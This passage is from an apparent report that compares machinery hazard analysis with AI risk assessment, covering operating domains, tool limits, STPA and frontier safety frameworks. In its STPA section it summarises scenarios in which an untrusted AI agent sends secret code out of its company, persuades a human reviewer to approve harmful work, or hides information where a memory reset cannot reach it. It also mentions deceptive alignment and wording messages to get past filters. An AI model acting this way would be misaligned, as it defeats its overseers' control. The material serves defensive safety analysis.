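A usage policy also gives the provider an incentive to forbid misuses instead of designing the system to handle them, as OpenAI's reliance on its user agreement in the Raine case illustrates. But the list of forbidden uses is worth keeping as a record of what the provider has foreseen, since a company whose terms forbid scam messages, for example, would find it hard to claim that it never considered them.

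### An operating domain for each deployment

Developers of self-driving cars limit their systems with an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which the system is supposed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes the same approach for AI systems in general. It argues that general models have been impossible to evaluate because, without such a domain, they have too many applications. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and that no standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle. It would go against established safety practice to assume that someone must first evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

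Khlaaf's domain has five categories:

- the application, such as health, law or finance;
- the people involved, including those whose data the system uses;
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system where a problem arises, such as the training data or the interface;
- protected characteristics such as race, age and disability;
- assets such as data, computing power and money.

The assessor works through combinations of the categories to find hazards, and does a separate risk assessment for each intended use. In one worked example, a skin cancer classifier, the application is health, the vector is the training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the data do not properly represent some groups of patients, so the classifier may miss a cancer on darker skin.

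This is the closest of the four substitutes to ISO 12100, and it suits a product like the classifier well, but it takes a lot of work. Khlaaf lists 17 sample applications, eight groups of people, six vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of assets. Taking one from each category gives 6,384 combinations for a single application and 108,528 for all 17. An assessor could dismiss many of them quickly, but Khlaaf wants every category considered, even where nobody sees a risk.

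A hospital could do this for one classifier, but a model developer could not do it for thousands of products, some of which it does not know about. A company that sells a general assistant to the public has a different problem, because its product falls under nearly all 17 applications.

Even for a system with one job, the description of its operating conditions tends to have gaps. Hallerbach (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, writes that these conditions are extremely difficult to define for complex AI systems and that the resulting domain is often incomplete, although certification in many fields requires a complete one.

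A written domain also needs to be enforced. An airline may intend its chatbot only for questions about flights, but a chatbot built on a general-purpose model will probably also answer a passenger who asks about chest pain, unless the airline has blocked the subject.

### Limits on affordances, access and users

Machines can have limiting devices, which physically stop them from exceeding a set pressure, speed or distance. The closest equivalent for an AI system is to withhold an affordance, which is something the system can act on, such as a tool, an account or money. An agent without access to a payment system cannot make a payment through it, however someone words the request. A developer could therefore state a system's limits in terms of what it can act on, who can use it and how they get access.

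Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, treats tools as defining the set of actions an agent can take. ChatGPT, for example, cannot read a user's Google Drive unless the user connects it or provides another route, such as a browser and a password. The set of tools corresponds well to the space limits of a press, and an engineer can check it in the configuration.

Stein also measured how these limits are changing, using 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI agents to other software. The study separates tools for reading data or for analysis from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use, measured by downloads.

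Only 14% of the tools gave agents access to an open-ended environment, such as a web browser or a whole computer, but these made up 45% of downloads. This is a serious problem for the approach because, while permission to read a calendar is a real limit, permission to use a browser covers banking, shopping, job applications and most of what people do online.

The percentages are rough because Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 tool packages, and a download doesn't show that an agent used the tool. The figures also overrepresent software developers. Human experts agreed with the automatic classification of environments as open-ended or constrained 72% of the time.

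Limits are also hard to set because other people can give a model new tools after its release. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added its own to its Claude chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to its chatbot in August. A developer that assessed its model only with the tools it supplied would not have tested calendar access until months after users could get it. People also use AI to write these tools. According to Stein, the share of new packages with visible signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

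The statement of limits also needs a time limit, because an agent's tools don't determine how long it works unsupervised. Stein cites a survey of companies with agents in use, in which 68% restricted their agents, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such a limit is easy to state and enforce.

A description of a system's affordances also does not cover the harm that words can do. A chatbot with no tools can still give a distressed teenager dangerous advice. For such products, the statement has to rely mainly on its third part, the description of the users. The ISO list of ages, abilities and levels of training is still a good place to start that description.

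### Observed use

A provider can also look at how people use its system. Anthropic publishes some of the largest such studies. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from the company's consumer chatbot and developer interface, from 5 to 12 February 2026. It sorted them by task, using a US government catalogue of the tasks in different occupations.

The ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of conversations on the chatbot, down from 24% three months earlier. On the developer interface, the share was 33%, up from 28% in August 2025. An assessor could cover most uses of a press by examining ten well-chosen tasks, but even a thorough examination of the chatbot's ten most common tasks would cover less than a fifth of its conversations.

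The mix also changes quickly. In three months, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on the chatbot, partly because of school holidays, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. On the developer interface, the shares of automated sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled. Yet almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier ones, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to set limits from logs.

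The list may be stable partly because of the method, though. A catalogue of occupations describes legitimate work, so a scam email would probably count as sales correspondence. New kinds of misuse could therefore appear without adding any new tasks to the list.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations into more than 30 categories by what they produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. These categories are very broad for a hazard analysis, since an explanation could concern the French Revolution or a drug overdose. The data on timing are more useful, because ISO tells designers to consider people who lack concentration or are under stress, and the data show when some of them are likely to be online. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends,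 and requests for advice on sleep peaked at around 5 a.m.

Usage logs from one product are a poor guide to how people use another. Stein compiled the share of computing and mathematical tasks from several studies. The share was 6.5% on Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and 36% on Anthropic's chatbot in November 2025. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, these tasks made up 58% of the text processed. The studies used different methods, but differences this large probably also reflect different users.

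Rare uses are easy to miss. If one conversation in a million involves an attempt to build a weapon, a random sample of a million has a 37% chance of containing none. A new product also has no logs, so its developer has to use those from an earlier product.

Observed use therefore works better for correcting limits the provider has already written down than for replacing them. Hallerbach proposes a similar method for other AI systems, which derives the operating domain afterwards from collected data. A provider could start with a domain for each product and revise it as logs come in. Only the company that runs the product can do this, and the model's developer is often a different company.

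### The robot arm and its integrator

Machine builders have long made a general-purpose product, the industrial robot arm. It can weld car bodies, stack boxes or load a press, depending on its program and the tool attached to it. In Europe, manufacturers usually sell the bare arm as partly completed machinery, with assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation instead of the declaration of conformity that a finished machine needs.

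An integrator then builds a working cell from the arm, a gripper, conveyors, sensors and fences. The integrator knows the application by this stage, so they can set limits for the whole cell and assess it like any other machine. According to the European Union, this assessment should cover the interactions between the components, including any partly completed machinery.

It makes sense to divide the work between the arm's manufacturer and the integrator. The manufacturer knows how fast each joint moves, how much the arm can lift and how reliably it stops. The integrator knows that this arm will hold a hot casting two metres from a corridor where visitors walk. McDermid and colleagues observe that a humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, where it may touch frail people. In a factory, the most important measure for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before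 maintenance starts.

In AI, the model developer is like the arm's manufacturer, and the downstream provider is like the integrator. An airline that builds a chatbot on another company's model can decide which subjects the chatbot covers, who can log in and how large a refund the chatbot may grant. These are proper limits, and the model developer could not have set them. The airline is also the only party that knows what its passengers ask.

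The comparison is weaker when it comes to the information each company receives. An integrator gets a data sheet with the arm's reach, load and speed, and can design the fence from it. A downstream provider gets test results and general warnings about a model whose behaviour nobody can specify completely. McDermid and colleagues say the developer's analysis would ideally tell downstream companies how a model can fail, so that they could work out what each failure would mean in their product. They say that how to do this is an open research question.

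They also warn that any part is difficult to assess without knowing its use. One of them advised on an electric car motor that might drive each wheel separately, only the rear wheels, or the rear axle together with each front wheel. Analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car. A language model can be used in far more arrangements than a motor.

A steel fence of the right strength and height keeps a robot arm away from people whatever makes the arm move, such as a programming error, a worn part or an intruder in the control system. A filter around a language model has to classify each message by its content, so someone can word a message to get past it.

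Finally, some AI products have no integrator. Developers sell their own chatbots straight to the public, which makes them responsible for the finished product as well as the model. People also download models and use them for whatever they like, and then nobody assesses the finished system.

### Whether safety belongs to the model or the product

The robot arm example suggests that most safety questions arise in the finished product. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a strong version of this argument for AI. It argues that, with a few exceptions, a safety question about a model is meaningful only if it specifies a context.

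Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures the recipient to a malicious page or attachment. The email may just mention an urgent deadline and include a link. It is malicious because of the page behind the link, which is not available to the model. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Likewise, a model that helps with an essay lacks information about whether the essay is homework.

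They say the same of disinformation. Even a model that refused to write anything false could summarise true news stories, and someone could then add misleading context. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy that found true but misleading content to be 50 times as influential on social media as false content.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Defences against phishing, for example, include email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. Such defences can fall outside the supply chain, because the company that runs the scanner may have no connection with the developer or the downstream provider. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context, and they still see some value in work on the models themselves.

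The argument about emails does not depend on how good the model is, so better training alone would not answer it. The argument is somewhat weaker for agents. An agent that picks the victim, writes the email and builds the fake login page has information about the whole scheme and could refuse. But a careful fraudster can split the job between several accounts or products, so that each handles only an innocent part.

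Usage data also support the emphasis on products. Anthropic rated from 1 to 5 how much decision-making people left to its models, and found more delegation in its coding agent than in its chat products for 26 of 31 types of output. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat products and one instruction in the coding agent. The difference in delegation remained between sessions on the same model.

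The bioweapons example is less convincing now than it was in 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the information is already on the internet and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. They said the only way to ensure a model didn't help was to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. A year later, developers were more cautious about their own models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports that Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or produce such weapons. OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Neither company showed that an attack would succeed, but both took precautions based on what the model could do, regardless of who was using it or why.

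Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. For example, filtering training data removes dangerous knowledge from the model, and so from every product built on it, but the model can still use that knowledge if a search tool supplies it.

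ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which resolves part of the dispute. Under this definition, the ability to help design a pathogen is a hazard of the model itself. Risk also depends on who is exposed and how, and these are features of the product and its surroundings. McDermid and colleagues define a hazard as a situation, so they would not call the ability itself a hazard. They instead compare dangerous capabilities to a bursting aircraft engine, which can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines far from the part that failed.

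On either definition, some problems travel with the model, and no integrator can remove them:

- **Dangerous capabilities.** A downstream provider can block questions about pathogens in its own product. The capability stays in the model and remains available through any other product that blocks them less well.
- **Shared faults.** An alignment failure in a widely used model, meaning a tendency to act against its developer's intentions, spreads to every agent built on it, as Stein notes. Adding a second model as a check may not help much. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations.
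- **Loss of the weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run it without any of the safeguards in the products around it. A downstream provider usually never holds them, so it cannot protect them.

Suppose 200 companies build products on the same model, and each product has a 99% chance of blocking a particular dangerous use. If their safeguards fail independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one product allows it. Each company could truthfully report that its own product was very likely to block the use, but an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Only the model developer can assess the combined risk, so the limits it sets for the model have to cover the capabilities that enable the dangerous use, even though it cannot list the products.

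How long such limits hold also depends on other developers. *Deep Ignorance* estimated that, in 2025, models with published weights trailed the leading models by only six to twelve months. A developer that keeps its weights private can control access to its own model, but if that estimate is right, it cannot expect to be able to prevent the same capability from becoming widely available for much more than a year.

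## Listing hazards: the machinery method and its trials on AI

After writing down the limits of the press, the designer lists everything within them that could hurt someone. In its practical guide ISO/TR 14121-2, ISO calls hazard identification the most important step in any risk assessment. A hazard left off the list may stay off it until someone gets hurt, whereas a designer who rates a known hazard too low has several chances to correct the rating.

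### Phase, task and zone

The guide's method has three steps. The designer first chooses a phase of the machine's life to analyse, such as installation or use, and the parts or functions that matter in it. The designer then lists the tasks people carry out in that phase. ISO's October 2025 draft requires every search to include 15 tasks, such as feeding the machine, changing a tool, clearing a jam and restarting after an unplanned stop.

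Finally, the designer considers each task in each hazard zone, which is any space in or around the machine where a hazard can reach a person. ISO's worked example is a hand-fed machine that cuts profiles into wood. It has four zones: the area around the cutter, the frame, the belt and pulleys, and the machine's surroundings. The example covers only setting up and operating the machine, but its list has at least 28 entries.

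Some hazards are unrelated to any task, so the designer must also think of events such as a lightning strike or a burst hydraulic hose. To help, ISO sorts hazardous events under ten origins, including moving parts, loss of stability, electrical equipment and the control system. For a press with four zones, the 15 tasks and ten origins make 600 combinations. Many need only a quick look, and a small team could probably review them all in a few days. Khlaaf's categories for AI systems gave more than 100,000 combinations.

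### Working back from harms or forward from faults

A team can search for hazards in two directions. The top-down route starts from a checklist of possible harms, such as cuts, crushing and hearing loss, and works back to whatever could cause them. For the press, the team might ask what could crush someone during each task. The slide could, whether it moves under power or falls under its own weight. The whole press could too, if it toppled while a crane was unloading it.

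ISO warns that teams rely too much on the checklist, and that an inexperienced team may not realise when it is incomplete. If the checklist omitted hearing loss, a team could examine every moving part of the press and never measure the noise. ISO therefore wants teams to use a checklist to prompt ideas beyond those it lists.

The bottom-up route starts from the hazards and considers every way something can go wrong, such as a failed component, a human error or an unexpected machine movement. The team might begin with the switch that detects whether a guard is closed. The switch could stick or work loose, or an operator could tape it down, and in each case the slide might move while the guard is open.

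A bottom-up search can be more thorough, but ISO warns that it can take a prohibitive amount of time. A press has many parts, most can fail in several ways, and most of those failures hurt nobody. One sensible compromise is to apply the checklist to the whole machine and keep the bottom-up search for the parts that safety depends on, such as the brake and the guard's switch.

### Three tasks on a hand-fed press

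Suppose the manufacturer now fits the press with an interlocking guard, a gate across the front that stops the motor when opened. The operator lays a metal blank on the die (the tool that shapes it), closes the gate and starts the stroke. The gate makes the press much safer, but it adds a few seconds to every cycle, so operators have a reason to bypass it.

| Task | Instructions | Predictable shortcut | Why people take it |
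|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding a blank | Close the gate before every stroke | Tape down the gate's switch and leave the gate open | It saves a few seconds thousands of times a week |
| Clearing a jam | Cut the power, prop up the slide with the steel block and use the hook | Open the gate and pull the piece out by hand | The motor has stopped, so the press looks safe |
| Changing the die | Close the gate for each trial stroke | Make trial strokes with the gate open | The gate blocks the view of the die |

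For each entry, ISO asks the team to record the hazard and its location, the people and tasks involved, and how the situation can lead to harm. The team can also note the severity of the harm and the existing protective measures. ISO wants the harm in terms specific to the machine, such as "fingers crushed by down-stroke of press when adjusting work-piece", because a single word like "crushing" tells the designer too little. A finished record for clearing a jam could look like this:

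| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Hazard and zone | Weight of the raised slide, above the die |
| People and task | Operator clearing a jam by hand, with the gate open and no block under the slide |
| Hazardous event | The jammed piece comes free or a worn brake slips, and the slide drops |
| Harm | Fingers crushed between slide and die, with permanent injury |
| Existing measures | The interlock stops the motor but does not hold up the slide. The steel block holds it up, but only if the operator fits it |

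The shortcut changes the last row. If the designer assumed that operators follow the manual, the steel block would count as full protection and the entry would look harmless. Once the shortcut is recorded, the interlock is the only measure left, and it may not be enough because a heavy slide can fall even when the motor isn't driving it.

### Why machine lists come close to complete

Machine designers have several advantages in this search. One is that ISO defines harm narrowly, so their hazard lists don't have to cover a faulty press that damages only its owner's reputation.

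Machines also have a limited number of ways to injure people. They can strike, crush, cut, burn, shock, deafen or poison them, or strain them through bad posture, and engineers know the physics of each. A new press may combine these hazards differently but is unlikely to add another kind. Most of these hazards act over short distances, so it makes sense to search for them by zone.

Accident records also help designers list hazards. In ISO's woodworking example, the designers knew before they began that most reported accidents involved contact with the cutter, often after the machine had thrown the workpiece back. They also knew that missing or unsuitable guards were common causes.

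For many types of machine, a committee has already listed the significant hazards and measures against them. ISO calls this list a type-C standard, and each one covers a single kind of machine. ISO tells designers to look for such a standard first and to check that it covers their machine and all its significant hazards. They then need a full risk assessment only for whatever the standard leaves out.

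People still do things in a workplace that no list predicted. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues describe a work cell that people share with a robot. They sorted human actions into intended use, accidental access and foreseeable misuse, and set out where the operator should be during each task. Cameras or other measuring systems then recorded where operators actually went. If operators' actual positions persistently differed from the planned ones, that was a first hint, though not sufficient alone, that the plan had missed hazardous situations. The method suits a robot cell because the hazard depends largely on where a person's body is.

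Much less of this support exists for general-purpose AI. The possible harms extend far beyond bodily injury and can occur a long way from the computer. The accident record is short, and no long-established standards list the significant hazards of each kind of product.

### Catalogues of risk sources

AI developers can still use the top-down method if someone writes the checklist. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) provides one for general-purpose AI. It covers model development, evaluation and deployment, as well as attacks, autonomous behaviour and cybersecurity. A separate part deals with impacts, including physical and financial ones, weapons, bias, privacy and the environment. The team put the catalogue in the public domain so that standards writers could copy it.

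Their "risk source" means roughly the same as ISO's "hazard", but it also includes weaknesses in safety measures. An inaccurate benchmark, for example, can be a risk source because it may lead a developer to believe that a dangerous model is safe. Machine designers similarly have to consider that a guard may fail.

Gipiškis and colleagues designed the catalogue as a checklist and say that neither it nor anything derived from it is exhaustive. They leave each developer to judge which entries matter for its system. A team can use the catalogue as a reminder to consider privacy, but it still has to work out how its own product might expose someone's medical history.

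### Starting from what a model can do

Before proposing operating domains for AI systems, Khlaaf helped develop a hazard analysis at OpenAI for Codex, a model that wrote computer code. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) found that they could not start from known hazards and failure modes, as is usual, because those of machine-learning models were often poorly understood. They therefore began by testing what Codex could do.

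The tests graded programming requests by difficulty, such as how many related variables a program had to track. Codex gave encouraging results with two or three variables but struggled with four or more. It also failed whenever a program had to coordinate several processes running at the same time. But it wrote enough standard machine-learning code to help a programmer who could correct the details.

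The team used these results in a hazard analysis of Codex as a service that outside customers could use. They looked for technical, social, political and economic hazards and rated the risks by probability, severity and, in some cases, whether the harm would fall mainly on one group of people. A model's strengths and weaknesses can both create hazards. Code that looks right but fails under load is a hazard for whoever relies on it, and the team noted that skill at writing machine-learning code could help people build further models faster.

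The method depends on the quality of the tests. Khlaaf and colleagues needed considerable expert effort to interpret the outputs, and a single word in the request often determined whether the code was correct. A failed test was therefore weak evidence that Codex lacked an ability. Later coding models handle much harder work, so a hazard list built on the 2022 results would be out of date for them.

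*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) also starts from what a system can do, but takes its method from nuclear power and spaceflight. Probabilistic risk assessment identifies chains of events that end in disaster and estimates how likely each is. If a cooling pump has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and its backup then has a 1% chance of failing too, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000 a year.

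The calculation requires parts with known failure rates, and a neural network cannot easily be split into such parts. Its behaviour may change after further training, and the system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

Their method examines "aspects" of the AI system instead of components. The main aspects are its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances. For example, an assessor might consider skill at persuasion, knowledge of banking and access to email together, and see that they could enable fraud. The assessor then traces the path between these aspects and harm in society, working both forward from the aspects and back from the harm. The assessor makes estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and must record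 the evidence and assumptions behind them. The team has turned the method into a workbook, which combines the estimates into a report card.

This bottom-up search grows very quickly. With 20 capabilities, 20 fields of knowledge and 20 affordances, there are 8,000 ways to pick one of each. Risks can also come from two capabilities working together, and allowing for pairs raises the number to 76,000. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore sample the possibilities systematically, which is practical but can leave gaps. They acknowledge that no current method can guarantee safety completely.

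They also identify a weakness in hazard lists that rely on capability tests. Benchmarks, evaluations and red-teaming set only a lower bound on what a model can do, since testers may miss a dangerous ability because they didn't try the right approach. A press designer, by contrast, can calculate the slide's maximum force from its design.

### Searching for unsafe control actions

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-stage method that treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas published its handbook in 2018, and engineers have used it in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry.

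1. The analysts list the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, so the term is closer to ISO's "hazardous situation" than to its "hazard".
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. The diagram shows the commands that each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
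3. They take each command, or control action, and ask how it could become unsafe. It might be missing, be harmful in itself, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or too short a time.
4. They work out why each unsafe action might happen, for example because a controller has a false picture of the process.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI company that uses a capable agent for its own research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The threat is that the agent sends secret code out of the company. The table shows one control action from this analysis next to the press interlock.

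| How the action becomes unsafe | Press: the interlock stops the slide | AI company: the safety team shuts down the agent |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The slide keeps moving with the gate open | The agent keeps running after it has sent code out |
| It does harm in itself | The slide stops halfway and traps the piece, so the operator reaches in | The team shuts the agent down although no code has left |
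| The timing is wrong | The slide stops after a hand has reached the die | The team delays the shutdown after an attempt |
| The duration is wrong | The slide moves again before the hand is out | The team keeps the agent off long after dealing with the incident |

The four questions are useful because they are mechanical. An analyst who thinks of a shutdown as a safety measure might otherwise never ask whether it could come too late, or why. Mylius suggests that it could be delayed because managers want to finish an important project and the safety staff lack the authority to overrule them. The shutdown mechanism works in this scenario, so an analyst who looked only for broken components would miss the problem.

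Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, of which the paper prints four. The control actions are numbered up to at least 24, so the four questions alone have to be put at least 96 times. The paper follows four unsafe actions through to their causes. Besides the delayed shutdown, these are:

- a memory reset that fails because of a software bug, with nobody checking whether it worked;
- a human reviewer whom the agent persuades to approve harmful work;
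- information that the agent stores where the reset does not reach it.

The analysis focuses on one threat and takes its setting from a published research sketch, so Mylius recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. All six losses, from secret code to reputation, are losses to the AI company, although Mylius notes that a full analysis might add others, such as harm to national security. The 18 hazards came from a threat model that the analysis assumes already exists. This made STPA better suited to finding new routes to a known loss than to finding losses that nobody had considered.

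In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested the method on three real AI projects. The first is a Dutch warning system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. The second is a Canadian project that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to automate insulin doses. The third covers image generators that artists use to plan videos.

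The team identified 14 losses across the three cases and drew nine control diagrams. Only two of the losses, the death or injury of a baby and that of a diabetic patient, would clearly count as harm under ISO's draft. Seven concern performance, such as lost time, money or reputation. The other five are social harms, including loss of privacy and of creative diversity. Under the machinery definition of harm, the image generators would have had no losses to list.

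There were three main kinds of unsafe control action. Some were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. Others came from poor design decisions or misuse, such as when developers set an image filter's threshold so that it lets harmful pictures through. The third kind came from poor coordination, such as when a development team receives incomplete safety requirements or has no time to meet them before a deadline.

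In the sepsis case, Rismani and colleagues found a hazard that testing the model alone could miss. The warning system might pass an accuracy test, yet a doctor who trusts it too much or misreads an alert could still make the wrong diagnosis. The hospital's rules also matter, because the system only advises doctors if they may ignore its alerts, but effectively controls part of the treatment if they have to act on them.

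STPA needed some changes to fit AI. A press can wear out, but it does not normally gain new functions between maintenance checks. An AI system's capabilities can change after an update, retraining or wider use while its safeguards stay the same, and the most important change to STPA was to add this as a cause of unsafe actions.

The image generators' open-ended uses were also a problem. The team found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for judging whether anyone within it could control a given hazard, so they confined that part of the analysis to producing and publishing a particular output, such as a storyboard for a video. This made the hazards manageable, but the result is of little help in assessing the hazards when someone uses the same generator to fake a photograph for a fraud.

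Rismani and colleagues also point out that three cases cannot represent all of AI, that none of the three involved an agent, and that diagrams of commands and feedback leave out much of how people influence each other. The work takes time, too. One co-author met the insulin researchers every month for eight months, and the image generator case required eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

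### What one team or method misses

Hazard lists depend on who writes them. In its guide, ISO recommends a team whose members know the machine's design, have worked with it, and understand its accident history, the relevant standards and human behaviour. ISO doesn't expect different teams to reach the same detailed results when they estimate the risks of similar situations. The guide gives no figure for how many hazards a typical team overlooks.

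The AI studies do not supply one either. A single author carried out each of the two STPA projects, although colleagues reviewed the work. Rismani and colleagues also checked their hazards against the literature and with experts. They acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the outcome, and recommend that several analysts compare their lists.

If two analysts list hazards separately, each finds 70% of them, and their omissions are independent, together they find 91%. In practice a second list will probably add less, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. Two software engineers might both miss a hazard that a nurse would notice. Comparing the lists also gives some basis for estimating how many hazards both analysts missed.

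The best evidence here that changing methods can uncover missed problems comes from a trial at Google, which Mylius cites. Two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, so the company's existing methods had evidently missed some serious problems. But the trial concerned reliability, and the judgement about the incidents was made in hindsight, when it is easier to recognise a defect as important. The figure also gives no information about which defects STPA missed.

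Mylius's comparison is weaker evidence. The STPA analysis found causes that were absent from Korbak and colleagues' earlier safety argument for the same scenario, but that argument was a sketch and not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found them. A fairer test would give several teams the same AI system and different methods, then compare their lists with each other and with the incidents that followed.

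Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the work, because STPA breaks the analysis into small, clearly defined questions. A second or third analysis would then take much less effort. But the analyses would not be independent if the models tended to miss the same hazards, and a person would still need to check whether the answers made sense.

### Which hazards belong in a safety case

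Developers increasingly present their conclusions in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Mylius found that the published frameworks of frontier developers mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of identifying hazards. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a similar criticism of the research on safety cases for frontier AI, finding it unclear which hazardous events a developer is supposed to identify.

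Part of the problem is inconsistent thresholds. An influential proposal by Clymer and colleagues concentrates on catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while others include a model's ability to help make weapons. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's pursuit of the wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions in damage, and who decides. A high threshold can also exclude flattery by a chatbot, which may cause psychological harm but not a catastrophe.

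Machine designers avoid this difficulty because they list hazards before they estimate severity. The press designer writes down a bruised hand as well as a crushed one, and decides afterwards which needs more work. A developer that lists only catastrophes has to judge severity before analysing how the harm would happen. That may save effort, but the developer then never properly estimates the severity of hazards that look minor at first, such as flattery.

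The critics also object that much of the research treats a safety case as a justification for releasing a finished model, on the grounds that tests found nothing seriously wrong. In aviation, a safety case rests on engineering decisions made throughout development, and tests are only one part of it. Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, which track the hazards an organisation must deal with and can be linked to the actions it assigns for each. Such a log would start with the first design decisions and continue until the developer retires the model.

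Wisakanto and colleagues also worry that a developer who wants a convincing safety case may define the context of use too narrowly and so leave out risks that people will meet in practice. This would be like setting the press's limits to include only operators who follow the manual.

The worked example in the 2026 critique doesn't solve the problem of selection. Feakins and colleagues base their argument on two "hazardous events" from earlier research: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In ISO's terms, the capability is only the hazard, and the hazardous event would come later, such as when someone obtains workable instructions from the model. A log that recorded only the capability would omit who might use it, through which product and despite which safeguards,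 details that the record for the press has to include.

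## How frontier developers choose which hazards to assess

Frontier developers publish their choice of hazards in safety frameworks. Each company names a few dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and describes the protections it intends to have once a model reaches that threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first frameworks voluntarily in 2023 and 2024. California now requires large developers to publish one, and writing one is part of the usual way to comply with the European Union's AI Act.

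### Three short lists

The latest frameworks are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. As of early December, it is unclear whether a new version is out.

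| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | tracked | tracked, along with radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | not on the list | tracked | tracked |
| AI that speeds up AI research | tracked | tracked | tracked |
| A model that works against its developer | tracked | under research | tracked, together with AI research |
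| Large-scale manipulation of people | not on the list | removed in 2025 | tracked since 2025 |

Only weapons and AI research appear on all three companies' lists. The companies sell similar products to similar customers, so the differences must come mostly from how they choose which hazards to assess. Two manufacturers of similar presses might disagree about how likely the slide is to fall, but both would assess that hazard.

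### How a hazard gets on the list

Anthropic's policy obliges the company to state its criteria in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. In the first of these reports, from February 2026, Anthropic gave four criteria:

- The potential damage is large and reasonably likely.
- AI clearly adds to the risk that other technologies and background conditions already create.
- The scenario makes sense in the light of history. Attacks that have been rare or minor get lower priority, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.
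- Some additional factors favour it, for instance because work on this threat would help with others, or because early warning signs would be hard to get.

Anthropic's exception for cases where AI changes the pattern partly addresses ISO's warning about clean accident records, but it depends on someone noticing that the pattern is about to change.

OpenAI's test is stricter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

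Almost none of the behaviour on ISO's list of foreseeable misuse could pass this test. When a lawyer cites invented cases in a court filing, the harm is plausible and measurable, but a court can usually correct it. The death of a distressed teenager is irreversible, but the test covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths.

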